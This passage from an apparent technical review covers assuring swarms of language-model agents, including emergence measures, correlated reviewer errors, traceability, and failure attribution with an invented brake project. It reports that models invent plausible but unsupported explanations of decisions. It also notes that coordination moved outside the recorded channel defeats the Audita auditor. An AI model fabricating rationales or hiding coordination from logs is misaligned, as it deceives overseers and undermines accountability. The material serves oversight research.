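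Suppose the target is 53. If all ten agents say 5, the total of 50 is too low, and if they all say 6, the total of 60 is too high. Agents that all react in the same way will alternate between 50 and 60 forever, even though going up after "too low" and down after "too high" is a sensible rule for each of them. They can reach 53 only by behaving differently from one another, for example if three say 6 and seven say 5. A budget for each agent would not reveal this problem, but the problem is not weakly emergent, because it can be predicted with simple arithmetic.

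Riedl looked for synergy, which is information that several agents provide together and none of them provides alone. Suppose two people each toss a coin and you want to know whether the coins match. Seeing one coin tells you nothing, while seeing both tells you everything, so all the information is synergistic. In general, the information that two sources X₁ and X₂ carry about an outcome Y divides into four parts:

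I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundant + unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + synergistic

Here I stands for mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Redundant information is available from either source. For a whole group, Riedl used a simpler score:

S = I(V now; V next) − Σₖ I(Xₖ now; V next)

V is the group's total error, Xₖ is agent k's guess adjusted for its equal share of the target, and Σₖ sums over all agents. A positive score means the group's current error predicts its next error better than the summed contributions of the separate guesses do. The score can miss synergy because information that several agents share is counted once for each of them, which lowers the score.

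Riedl ran 600 groups of GPT-4.1 agents. One third had only the rules of the game, another third also had invented personalities, and the rest had both plus an instruction to think about what the other agents might do. Overall, the groups in all three conditions showed synergy. The guesses of three agents taken together reliably helped to predict the group's next error only in the groups with the added instruction, which Riedl interprets as those groups settling into stable coordination. Success rates did not differ significantly between the three conditions. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but groups with more of both did better.

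These results are statistical evidence of emergence, but they would not help an assessor much, because she has only one swarm to judge. Only about 3.5% of Riedl's groups showed significant synergy individually, while a well-calibrated test would flag about 5% of groups that had none. The evidence became strong only when Riedl combined hundreds of groups. The evidence also comes from a single game, which Riedl chose because it rewards agents for complementing one another.

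Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, argue that researchers should call a system's behaviour emergent only if it carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter to the task. This rule would give a more precise meaning to claims like the one Wach and colleagues make for MACQ, their procurement swarm. It differs from Bedau's definition, because the matching coins are purely synergistic and yet anyone can work out the answer without a simulation.

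Riedl and Rosas also report that the full calculation becomes intractable with six or more sources, so the brake team would reach the limit as soon as one of its five agents started a helper. They point out that the failure of one member can destroy synergy, while redundant information survives. If a team's good results depend on synergy, changing a single agent is a reason to test the whole team again.

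### When agents merely coordinate badly

Most failures recorded in groups of agents have more ordinary explanations than emergence. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied more than 1,600 annotated records of runs from seven popular multi-agent frameworks. From a close analysis of 150 records, they identified 14 types of failure, which they grouped under specification, misalignment between agents, and verification. Failures of specification and verification are familiar from any engineering project. Misalignment between agents involves interaction, but a misunderstanding visible in a transcript is not enough to show emergence. Cemri and colleagues classified the failures but did not test whether anyone could have predicted them from the agents separately.

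*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for agents under a central coordinator. The 17.2 figure sounds like emergence. The researchers tested 260 combinations of model, task set and arrangement, giving each arrangement the same tools and the same limit on total text. The table gives their averages, and its fourth column can be calculated from the shares of tasks solved.

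| Arrangement | Who exchanges messages | Tasks solved | Tasks failed, relative to one agent | Error amplification in the traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | Nobody | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent | Nobody; a program joins the outputs | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | Every agent with every other | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Centralised | A coordinator with each agent | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
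| Hybrid | A coordinator with each agent, and some agents with one another | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

The independent agents never communicate, so their errors cannot spread from one to another. The amplification figure of 17.2 is an estimate, based on the text the agents produced, of the extra work that coordination failures cause, not of the increase in wrong answers. Independent agents failed 63.0% of tasks and single agents 53.4%, a ratio of about 1.2. When Kim and colleagues fitted a statistical model to predict success, this measure of amplification had no significant effect of its own. Nothing checked the independent agents' work before a program combined it, which is a form of poor coordination.

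The kind of task made far more difference. On financial analysis, where agents could study filings, news and operations in parallel, a central coordinator raised the success rate by 80.8% relative to a single agent. On a planning task in Minecraft, every group did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. To make one item, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted it. A group divided this among three agents, two of which did unnecessary work. On repairs to real software, the closest of the six task sets to the coding agent's job, all the groups did somewhat worse than a single agent, though there were only 20 problems for each combination.

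Communication introduced its own errors, such as misread messages and conflicts over who should do what. Kim and colleagues put these coordination failures at 1.8% in the centralised arrangement, 3.2% in the decentralised one and 12.4% in the hybrid. None of their arrangements was a full swarm, because the experimenters fixed which agents could communicate with each other. They tested at most nine agents and left open whether larger groups would specialise or organise themselves without being told to.

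Later work has mostly refined this picture. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that teams of about eight agents used the least text per agent when building applications, and that larger teams used more. This result is about resource use and doesn't show whether the teams did anything unforeseen.

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,211 failed runs in which agents discussed a problem over several rounds, on subjects ranging from medicine to coding. The agents more often failed to recover from an error or handled agreement badly than made isolated mistakes in the first round. For instance, they dropped a correct answer that only a minority held. Many of the failures appeared after the agents had first seen one another's answers.

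An agent that answers correctly alone but switches to a wrong answer in a group would pass an individual test, so these failures are consistent with the argument that safe agents can form an unsafe group. They are weaker evidence of emergence, because an engineer might predict many of them by showing a single agent a few wrong answers and checking whether it changes its own. Pitre and colleagues also studied only failed runs, which excludes every case in which seeing the others' answers helped an agent correct a mistake.

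## Whether agents that check one another fail independently

Many swarm designs have agents review one another, because seeing another agent's work can help an agent correct a mistake. In the invented brake project, the manager adds three reviewing agents that run on the same language model as the rest of the team. In a trial, each missed one defect in ten. He tells the assessor that three reviews will therefore let through only one defect in a thousand, because 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001.

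His argument assumes that each reviewer misses a defect with probability 0.1 and that the misses are independent, meaning that one reviewer missing a defect doesn't change the probability that the next will miss it. The trial supports the 0.1 figure but gives no evidence of independence, because the company counted each reviewer's misses separately.

### When some defects are harder to find

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, examined the same premise for N-version programming. In this method, several teams write the same program separately, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority output. They defined θ(x) as the proportion of all the programs such teams might write that fail on input x. Their reasoning also applies to reviewers if x is a defect and θ(x) is the probability that a reviewer misses it.

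Suppose that the reviewers work alone and never see one another's reports. The chance that two of them miss a particular defect is then θ(x)². Averaged over all defects, this gives

P(both miss) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

Here E is the average over defects, and Var is the variance, which measures how much θ differs between defects. The manager's calculation includes only (E[θ])². The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every defect is equally hard to find, which Eckhardt and Lee think is unlikely in most applications. Reviewers can therefore miss the same defects without influencing one another.

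The effect can be large. Suppose that the trial used 1,000 defects. Of these, 900 were easy, and a reviewer misses each with probability 0.01. The other 100 were hard, and a reviewer misses each with probability 0.91. One reviewer lets through 9 easy defects and 91 hard ones, so the average miss rate is still 0.1. But the next reviewer now faces a set of leftovers that are nearly all hard, and misses 83 of the 100. After the last reviewer, 75 remain:

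0.9 × 0.01³ + 0.1 × 0.91³ ≈ 0.075

This is 75 times as many as the manager promised. The company would need 49 such reviewers to get down to one defect in a thousand.

These invented numbers make the hard defects very hard. Eckhardt and Lee also considered a milder hypothetical case in which even the worst inputs cause only 10% of programs to fail, and a single program fails on average twice in 10,000 runs. If failures were independent, five programs voting together would fail less than once in a billion runs, but under their model it takes seventeen programs to achieve that.

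### Common-cause failure

A common-cause failure occurs when several supposedly separate safeguards fail for the same reason. An aircraft crashed because a single mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system, as Knight and Leveson (1986) recount in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

Hardware engineers often allow for such failures with the beta-factor model. It assumes that a fixed fraction β of each part's failures have a cause that disables all the parts at once, and that the remaining failures are independent. For three reviewers who each miss a defect with probability p,

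P(all miss) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)³

If p and β are both 0.1, the result is about 0.011, or eleven times the manager's figure. Nearly all of it comes from βp, which stays the same however many reviewers the company adds. The model is cruder than Eckhardt and Lee's because it treats every failure as either wholly shared or wholly separate, but it needs only one extra number, β. Engineers can estimate β for hardware from records of past failures, but the brake company has no such records for its reviewing agents.

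The reviewers' failures could have many shared causes. The reviewers run on the same model, read the same repository and work from the same requirements. If the whole team has come to measure R1's delay from when the computer receives the pedal signal, a reviewer that does the same will approve a budget that leaves out 30 milliseconds.

### Programs written separately

Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They gave 27 students at two American universities the same specification and told them not to discuss it with one another. It described an anti-missile program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each student's program had to pass 200 random tests, and all 27 then ran on the same million test cases.

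Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many as expected if the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, and eight failed together on two of those tests.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. More than one student tested whether three points lie on a straight line by checking whether the angle between them was zero, forgetting that it could also be 180 degrees. One program with this fault failed on 231 inputs and another on 37, all of which were among the 231. Knight and Leveson do not blame the specification, which had already been debugged in an earlier experiment. They found that about half of all the faults involved two or more programs. One explanation they offer is that compilers and tests mostly catch faults unique to one program, so the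 surviving faults are disproportionately shared.

The experiment used one small problem, and most of the students had less than a year of programming experience outside their degrees. Knight and Leveson concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than a calculation assuming independent failures predicts, not that it is useless.

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with the same specification. They used 23 language models in five agent tools to write programs in three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests. On 429 of the million test cases, two or more of these 48 programs failed, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many of the programs contained the same geometrical mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given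 size, they computed the circle that passes through all three points, which can be larger than the smallest circle that contains them.

Using different agent tools did not prevent programs from failing on the same inputs. Among the programs that failed at all, 158 pairs came from different tools, and 87 of these pairs failed on exactly the same inputs.

Majority voting among three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. More than half of the 387 came from a single program that failed 10,469 times, and when only one of the three programs has a fault, the other two outvote it. But the worst groups of three failed 419 times because two or more of their members shared a fault.

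Both experiments measured how programs fail, not how reviewers miss defects. These two kinds of failure are probably related, since an agent that would have computed the wrong circle itself is unlikely to object when another agent does.

### Mistakes that language models share

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions on one leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and usually more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Agreement was higher between models from the same company, and between more accurate models even when they came from different companies.

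These percentages cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they do not give the chance that two reviewers both miss a defect. Random choice is also a low baseline, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. But the results matter for a reviewer that works out its own answer and compares, because it will approve a wrong answer if it has made the same mistake. Kim, Garg and colleagues saw this when they used some models to grade others. The graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company.

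Mixing models can help somewhat. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models write programs for 224 contest problems, in five programming languages and with three styles of prompt. They put the programs into groups of three that voted, and compared the resulting improvement with what would be expected if failures were independent. Groups from a single model achieved 27% of the expected improvement, and groups from at least two models achieved 44%. Mixing styles of prompt made little difference, which counts against the brake team's design, because its agents differ only in their instructions. Failures overlapped even more on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum size, which are the kind that worry safety engineers most.

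Yet the single-model groups solved slightly more problems (92% compared with 90%), which suggests that they contained better programs to begin with. A company that adds a weak model for variety could end up worse off.

Nogueira and colleagues also found that the stronger models' failures were less like those of other models, which seems to conflict with what Kim, Garg and colleagues report. But Nogueira and colleagues measured whether programs fail the same tests, while Kim, Garg and colleagues measured whether models choose the same wrong option. An assessor should not assume that better models will make reviewers either more or less independent.

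Requirements and other documents are harder to study than code because no test suite shows when two of them are wrong in the same way. Topcu, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Trust at Your Own Peril*, had three language models write parts of the documents for an unmanned ground vehicle, and compared the results with documents that experts had written for a teaching case. An algorithm that measures how closely machine-written text resembles human text gave the best set, from a version of Claude, 0.99 out of 1. People then read that set closely and found three recurring kinds of fault:

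- The model wrote firm "shall" requirements where the document called for a broad statement of need. This happened in more than half of 35 answers.
- It gave numbers with no basis. It put the cost of one vehicle at 383 million dollars, where the experts had put it at 0.6 million.
- It added demands that nobody had made. For a vehicle whose job is to detect mines, it asked for protection against disease and natural disasters.

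The close reading covered only one model, long since replaced by newer ones, so it cannot show that different models share these faults, but it does show that a model can repeat the same kinds of fault. If a second copy of the model reviews the documents and also treats an early "shall" as good practice, it will miss most faults of that kind. A much simpler check would have caught the error in the cost figures. The model put the total cost of owning the whole fleet at 25 million dollars, less than a tenth of its price for a single vehicle.

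### What a second review adds

Few of these studies measured reviews directly. In *Adversarial Review* (2026), one agent wrote code, one or two reviewers commented on it, and the first agent revised it once. After revision, 77% of the programs passed their tests with one reviewer and 75% with two reviewers working separately, a difference small enough to be noise. These figures count only passing programs, so the extra reviewer may still have found defects that the single revision failed to fix.

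*When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) counted how many planted errors reviews found. Two reviews by the same model in fresh sessions together found 42.7% of the errors, while one such review and one by a different model found 56.7%. The researchers chose this comparison after the fact and used one of the better combinations of runs. They also did not manually check the program that matched reviewers' comments to errors. Three runs of the same-model review found 56, 37 and 29 errors, so luck may explain part of the gap.

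A reviewer also needs something to compare the work with. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that a reviewer who has only the code can check it only against itself. Such a reviewer might notice that a routine can crash, but could not tell that a limit of 250 milliseconds should have been 150.

### Making the checks different

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended Eckhardt and Lee's model to versions that teams develop by deliberately different methods. They showed that using different methods makes it less likely that several versions fail together. For two methods of review, A and B, the formula becomes

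P(both miss) = E[θA] × E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

Cov is the covariance, which is positive if the two methods tend to miss the same defects. Unlike a variance, it can be negative. This happens when the defects that are hard for one method are easy for the other, and the pair then misses fewer defects than two independent reviewers would.

The table applies this to the earlier example of 1,000 defects. In every row, each reviewer finds 100 of them hard and misses 100 in total, and only the overlap between the reviewers' hard defects changes.

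| Hard defects that the two reviewers have in common | Defects that both miss |
|---|---|
| All 100 | 83 |
| 50 | 42 |
| 10 | 10, the same as for independent reviewers |
| None | 2 |

Evidence from generated code suggests that giving the same model new instructions would reduce the overlap in failures very little, and that using a different model would reduce it somewhat more. Replacing one of the language models with another kind of checker is a bigger change. A compiler rejects a missing bracket every time, however persuasive the agent's comments are. A solver can confirm that no permitted combination of delays exceeds 150 milliseconds, and a simulator can show the car stopping late. Each detects only certain kinds of defect, but the defects it misses have little to do with how a language model processes a document.

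An agent's mistake can still reach a solver or simulator through the inputs. If the agent that measured R1's time limit from the wrong point also writes the solver's formula or sets up the simulator, the result will confirm the mistake.

Testing can also make the remaining failures more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging makes each version more reliable but may make the versions less diverse. If all the agents revise their work until it passes the same test suite, the remaining defects will be those the suite cannot detect. The brake company should therefore hide some of its tests from the agents.

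Human reviewers know things missing from the agents' files, such as how a car feels on a wet road. But people can share misconceptions with one another, as the students who forgot about 180 degrees did, and with models trained on what people have written. A human reviewer will probably be more independent if she works out what the requirement means before reading the agents' explanation of how they met it.

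### What the assessor should ask for

The assessor needs to know how often the second reviewer also misses a defect that the first missed, not how independent language models are in general. The manager assumed a rate of 0.1, but in the example with hard and easy defects it was 0.83.

The company can estimate how often its reviewers miss the same defects by planting known defects and recording which reviewers find each one. Suppose it plants 200 defects, and reviewers A and B each miss 20, including 15 that both miss. If their misses were independent, they would both miss only about 2. B caught 5 of the 20 defects that A missed, so the second review removed a quarter of the remaining defects, not the nine-tenths the manager had claimed. That estimate is uncertain because it is based on only 20 defects, and B's true miss rate on defects that get past A could be anywhere from about 50% to 90%.

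A perfect score on a small trial would not prove much either. To show with 95% confidence that B misses fewer than a tenth of the defects that get past A, B would have to catch all 29 out of 29 such defects. Since A misses one defect in ten, the company would have to plant about 290 defects to get 29 that A misses.

The choice of defects also matters. *Pramana* (2026), a proposal for verifying claims in networks of agents, points out that measuring a reviewer's accuracy requires known right answers, and that test suites supply only some of them because they miss bugs too. Planted defects come with known answers, but whoever plants them can include only the kinds they have thought of. The assessor should ask for defects that earlier projects found late, on the test track or after the cars were sold, and for wrong requirements as well as wrong code.

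False alarms also matter when agents check one another. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that language models can reject correct code as well as accept faulty code, and that more elaborate prompts can make them criticise correct code more. If three independent reviewers each wrongly rejected 20% of correct routines, about 49% of correct routines would receive at least one objection. A swarm that had to resolve every objection would then rewrite a lot of correct code, and each rewrite could introduce a defect.

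The manager doesn't have any of these figures yet. The assessor also learns that the manager's three reviewers can read one another's comments before writing their own, so she counts their reviews as one.

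## Traceability of a swarm's work

The assessor counted the three reviews as one because she had learned what each reviewer could read before it wrote its comments. She needs the same kind of information about everything else the swarm produced. Engineers call this traceability, a word they use for two different records.

An artefact trace records the links from a hazard to the requirements, design, code and tests that deal with it. A provenance record shows which agent made or changed an artefact, from which inputs and on whose authority.

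### Two records of one requirement

In the invented brake project, the artefact trace for R1 uses five links to connect six items in order: lost braking, the safety goal, R1, the software requirement under R1, the coding agent's routine, and a test.

This trace can be complete even when the provenance record is missing. Suppose every link is in place and the test passes, but all five agents save their work under one shared account. The assessor then cannot tell that the coding agent wrote both the routine and its test, because the trace would look the same if the testing agent had written the test.

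The provenance record can also be complete while the trace is missing. Suppose the log holds every message and every change to every file. It shows that the design agent allowed 60 milliseconds for the motors after opening the supplier's data sheet, but nobody linked that figure to R1. An engineer considering the cheaper, slower motor can find out which agent chose the figure but not which requirement depends on it, so she may approve the motor without realizing that the brakes would no longer meet R1.

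Neither record shows why somebody made a decision. The budget has 20 milliseconds in reserve, for example, and an engineer who wants to use them needs to know why they were reserved.

### How agents create an artefact trace

ISO 26262 requires engineers to work out what a change will affect, and they need an artefact trace to do it. Engineers often reconstruct the links after the work is finished. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Driven Discipline for Multi-Agent LLMs*, had agents write the links while producing the artefacts. Their method, RADIANT, is a pipeline, because the agents take turns in a fixed order:

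1. An engineer writes the requirements by hand in a structured form. This is the only manual step.
2. Agents extract the concepts that the requirements mention, write a small modelling language for that kind of system, use it to model the system, and write a state machine that describes how the system behaves.
3. At each of these four stages, one agent drafts the artefact, another checks it, and a trace agent records which requirement led to which element.
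4. Ordinary software stores each link with the location and version of the items it joins. If a requirement's text no longer matches its stored version, the software follows the links and lists the affected elements.

Wei and colleagues tried this on an underwater vehicle, with ten runs on each of three language models. They compared some of the links with a reference they had written by hand. The table gives the agreement as F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when links are wrong or missing.

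| | Links to concepts | Links to the state machine |
|---|---|---|
| Links whose target exists | 100% | 100%, 97% and 73%, depending on the language model |
| Requirements with at least one link | At least 98% | 67% for two of the language models |
| Agreement with the reference (F1) | 0.53 to 0.72 | 1.00 |

The perfect score came from an easy task, because Wei and colleagues had written a separate requirement for each change of state, and each of these had exactly one right target. R1 has no single target, since it depends on the sensor, two messages, the computer and the motors. The same limit applies to their test of change analysis. They altered each of 18 requirements in every run, and the software listed exactly the right element all 180 times for each language model.

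The time saving is easier to believe. Six people took between 35 and 62 minutes to trace one change by hand and about a minute to check the automated result, but nobody scored the accuracy of either analysis.

This method could miss changes made by a swarm. RADIANT does not update the requirements when the generated models are edited, and it checks for changes only by comparing the text of the requirements. In the invented brake team, any agent can edit any file at any time. If one changed the motor's 60 milliseconds to 85 in the design, R1's text would stay the same and RADIANT would not report the change.

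### Digital threads

A digital thread extends the artefact trace over a product's whole life, linking what users asked for, what engineers built, how they tested it and how it performs in use. In a set of company slides, *Agentic AI for Lifecycle Traceability*, Jaskie (2025) proposes letting an agent search such a thread. The thread is a knowledge graph, which stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "this routine satisfies this requirement".

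In one of Jaskie's examples, an engineer asks why a sensor jitters in flight. The agent traces the flight data to a subsystem, the subsystem to revision 3.1 of its design, which had thermal problems, and that revision to a test report. The links could support each of these steps, but the engineer still has to test whether heat causes the jitter.

Another example is the question of which requirements nobody has tested yet. An agent can list the requirements that have no link to a test, but the list is correct only if the links are. Jaskie reports no evaluation of the proposal.

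### Links that exist but are wrong

Software can easily check that a link has a target. Every concept link in Wei and colleagues' runs had one, but agreement with the reference was only 0.53 to 0.72. Missing links may explain some of that shortfall, but software that checks only for a target cannot detect a wrong link. In the brake project, R1 might link to a test that starts its clock 30 milliseconds late, when the computer receives the pedal signal. R1 would then be untested even though the link exists and the test passes.

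Small error rates also add up along a chain. If each of R1's five links is correct with probability 0.95 and the errors are independent, the whole chain is correct with probability

0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

The US study of hydraulic brakes derived 198 functional safety requirements. If each had a chain like R1's and errors were independent, about 45 chains would contain at least one wrong link. If no chain contained more than one wrong link, the probability that a chain is fully correct would be 0.75, and about 50 chains would be faulty. If wrong links always occurred together, that probability would be 0.95, and about 10 chains would be faulty. With independent errors, each link would have to be correct about 99.8% of the time for 99% of chains to be fully correct.

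Engineers meet a similar problem inside a single model. A SysML v2 compiler will accept a connection between a fluid port and an electrical one, because the grammar is correct. *Automated Semantic Fault Localization in INCOSE SysML v2* (Al-Shami, Vepsäläinen and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,402 faulty models that break written rules about which ports and units fit together, but that the compiler accepted. Extra training on such faults raised the share that small language models could repair from under 3% to over 91%. The prompts included the relevant rules, so the result applies to faults already covered by a written rule.

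Similar rules could catch some wrong trace links. For example, a rule might require a timing requirement and its test to name the same start event, which would expose the wrong link from R1. For other errors, people can check a random sample. If they check 59 links and all are right, the assessor can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all the links are wrong. To be equally confident that fewer than 1% are wrong, she would need 299 links without an error.

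### Why a decision was taken

If an engineer asks the design agent why it kept 20 milliseconds in reserve, the answer will probably be sensible, but it is weak evidence of what caused the decision. A language model generates an explanation the same way it generates any other text, not by reading out the calculation behind its earlier choice. The figure may have come from an old file that was in the agent's context at the time. An explanation written before the decision is somewhat better evidence because it could influence the decision, but the model might have chosen 20 milliseconds whatever the explanation said.

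*Models as Governed Interfaces for AI-Native MBSE* (Gower, Henshaw and Ji, 2026) shows how readily language models supply reasons missing from the record. The researchers used a public SysML v2 model of the Apollo 11 mission and asked questions such as why the rocket's first stage had five engines. The SysML file gives the number of engines, the thrust of each (6,770 kilonewtons) and the minimum total thrust (34,500 kilonewtons), but does not connect them. Five engines produce only 33,850 kilonewtons, and nothing in the file flags the conflict. The reasons for preferring five engines to four are in committee papers from 1961, outside the file.

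Gower and colleagues put fifteen such questions to three commercial language models. When the prompt added deadline pressure, nine of fifteen answers contained claims that the file could not support. All the invented claims were historically plausible, and those from the strongest model were the most fluent. They then added notes by hand on where values came from and how settled they were. When the prompt told the models to respect those notes, only one answer in 45 was unsupported, and the failures under deadline pressure fell by half.

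The language models in this test explained people's decisions, so the test is only indirect evidence about agents that explain their own. It also used only one rocket, a famous one about which the models already had a great deal of information.

A stated reason can still be useful as a claim to check. If the design agent writes that the reserve covers slow motors in cold weather, an engineer can check this against the cold-chamber results. If the results support the claim, the safety case can use it, whether or not that reason caused the agent's choice. The actual cause matters when the decision was wrong, because the same cause may have affected other decisions.

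### Conditions on reading and writing

Gower and colleagues propose to treat the shared engineering model as an interface with conditions on reading and writing. Software reading the model should be able to look up how any value was derived, how settled it is, who produced it and by what method, and where the evidence is. They add a condition, which they call a hypothesis, that the record should show how an AI agent's contribution entered the model. A gate would refuse any change to the model that breaks one of eight constraints. The examples in the table are invented.

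| What the gate requires | In the brake project |
|---|---|
| A source for each value, and for each number a calculation or a marker saying that the basis is still open | The motors' 60 milliseconds cites the data sheet and carries an "open" marker |
| A status from a fixed list | The 60 is an assumption until somebody measures it |
| A name, date and reason for lowering a status | No agent can quietly turn a measured value back into an assumption |
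| For safety-critical elements, full provenance and a link to evidence that opens | The link to the data sheet works |
| A signature on anything an AI agent writes, which then waits in quarantine | The 60 is not yet part of the official budget |
| A recorded review by somebody other than the author before release from quarantine | The systems engineer approves the 60 |
| No circular derivations | The 60 does not rest on a total that already includes it |
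| Identifiers that each lead to exactly one element | There is only one "motor delay" |

Most of these mechanisms are old, and Gower and colleagues claim only the combination as new. They have not built the gate, and their Apollo test covered only the read side. The gate would also check form more than content, so it would accept a link to the wrong data sheet as long as the link opened, and a review by somebody who approves everything.

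The work required is another obstacle. Gower and colleagues note that traceability schemes have often failed because the people who enter the data are not those who benefit. Agents could complete the fields, which would remove much of that burden but could also fill the record with "open" markers. People would still have to spend time on the reviews. The brake company gave up its pipeline because approvals were slow, and the quarantine would bring back some of that waiting.

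### Finding the step that caused a failure

After a failure, engineers want to know which agent caused it and at which step. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a counterfactual definition, under which a step is decisive if correcting it and letting the run continue would have prevented the failure. A failure may have several decisive steps, and the usual task is to find the earliest.

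An early test of automated attribution was Who&When, a set of 184 logs of failed runs that Zhang and colleagues published in 2025. Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, report that the best methods in the original study, which use a language model to read and judge the log, named the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2% of the time. A blind guess in a team of five would name the right agent 20% of the time. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that the agent is easier to identify than the step because each agent acts many times in a run, so a judge can pick the wrong step and still name the right agent. An engineer who knows only that the coding agent was at fault may still have to read hundreds of its messages.

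Later results are better at identifying the step, but not good enough to settle a dispute. Du and Chen ran three kinds of judge on the same logs, using the language model Qwen2.5-72B. The judges found the right agent in 41% to 51% of cases and the right step in 26% to 34%. *DCFA* (2026) describes attribution by language models as often shallow and worse on long logs, which swarms produce. *StepFinder* (Zhu, 2026) reports a method that finds the right step on Who&When more often than such judges, in 79% less time than the fastest of them.

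The reference answers are uncertain too. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) reports that people who label failures by hand often disagree. Its own judge only reasons about what a correction would have changed, without rerunning anything. Many failures also have no single faulty agent or step, so *ASCon* (2026) and the survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) allow for several in one failure.

In an invented example, two brake agents each add a filter that smooths the pedal signal and delays it by 25 milliseconds. Together, the filters raise the total delay for R1 from 130 to 180 milliseconds, above the limit of 150. Removing either filter still leaves 155 milliseconds, so a method that corrects one step at a time finds no decisive step, even though removing both would bring the total back to 130.

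### Audita

Du and Chen designed Audita to handle such cases, mainly for groups of robots under the command of language models. It can also start from a failed product, such as a brake controller that takes longer than 150 milliseconds. It works in five steps:

1. Every message carries its author's signature, references to the earlier messages it acts on, and the effect it should have. At regular intervals, software condenses all new messages into one short fingerprint and gives copies to several parties, such as the operator and the insurer. Anyone who later changes or deletes a message breaks the match with the fingerprint.
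2. An investigator states the harmful outcome as a condition, and Audita follows the references back from it.
3. A gate drops every message whose effect never reached the outcome, such as a filter that another agent removed before the final build.
4. Audita looks for the smallest sets of messages whose removal would have prevented the outcome, and gives each a grade.
5. It reruns events without the supposed cause, and reports the cause only if the risk of the outcome falls by a set amount.

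The grade for a cause is

ρ = 1 / (|X| + |W|)

where |X| is the number of messages in the set and |W| is the number of other messages that the test has to hold fixed at their actual values. A message that alone made the difference gets 1. The two filters form a set of two with nothing held fixed, so each gets 1/2. A missing action, such as a required review that nobody carried out, can get a grade as well.

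Audita reports separately whether an agent caused the outcome and whether it broke a duty that the operator had registered for it. An agent may have done one without the other.

Du and Chen prove several guarantees about Audita, assuming that the system can repeat a run exactly, that agents influence one another only through recorded messages, and that nobody steals a signing key. Audita then never finds an agent culpable if that agent's own signed conduct met its duties. Other agents can still make the agent a cause of harm, for instance by deciding to do something harmful whenever it sends an ordinary message. Deleting evidence makes the grades less certain and leaves a visible gap, but cannot produce a clean acquittal.

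They also prove that no auditor working from the record alone can both catch every wrong answer that caused harm and clear every agent that made an honest mistake, because that would require knowing the right answers. If the design agent follows all its rules but miscalculates a delay, Audita will find no breach, and somebody else has to find the miscalculation.

For the first test, Du and Chen planted faults in a team of language-model agents that solved school mathematics problems. They measured the total difference between the reported grades and the true ones. The difference was 0.589 for a language-model judge, 0.223 for the best existing method and 0.159 for the version of Audita that does not see the right answers. However, the true grades took account of the agents' duties, which the rival methods had no information about. Without that information, Audita's difference was 0.408, worse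 than that of the best existing method.

A second test used a simulated factory with incidents based partly on 42 records of real robot accidents. Audita made no errors, but the true grades came from its own definition, so this shows only that the software computes the definition correctly, not that the definition is right. The comparison with judges is more informative. When no agent had caused an accident, the judges blamed somebody in every run, although the prompt allowed "none" as an answer. In the same simulation, forged entries in an unsigned log caused an innocent agent to be blamed in all 450 trials, while the same forgeries had no effect on the signed log's results.

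Three results show limits to what Audita could do for a development swarm. When Du and Chen moved 31% of the coordination outside the recorded channel, Audita could no longer detect a responsibility share of 0.157. The time to grade an incident doubles with each additional candidate message, from about a second for 8 candidates to a minute for 14, and at that rate 30 would take about 47 days. Audita's advantage over the judges also depends on replaying runs, which is impossible with the Who&When logs. On those logs, a reduced version did about as well as the judges, finding the right agent 41% of the time and the right step 32% of the time.

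### Replaying runs that never repeat

In a counterfactual replay, engineers restore the files and messages to their state just before a suspect step, change that step and let the agents carry on. If the system is deterministic, one replay is enough, because any difference in the outcome must come from the change.

Runs of language-model agents can rarely be repeated exactly. Du and Chen achieved exact repetition by fixing the language model's weights, the random seeds and the versions of all tools, and by running one replay at a time on an otherwise idle server, which avoids rounding differences. A company that rents its language model from a provider controls few of these conditions. Its agents may behave differently in a replay even if nobody changes anything.

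Engineers then have to compare rates. Suppose that they replay the brake team's run 100 times without a change and the brakes miss the limit in 60 of the runs, while with the suspect step corrected they miss it in 35 of 100. Audita reports a cause only if the difference exceeds the required fall in risk by at least

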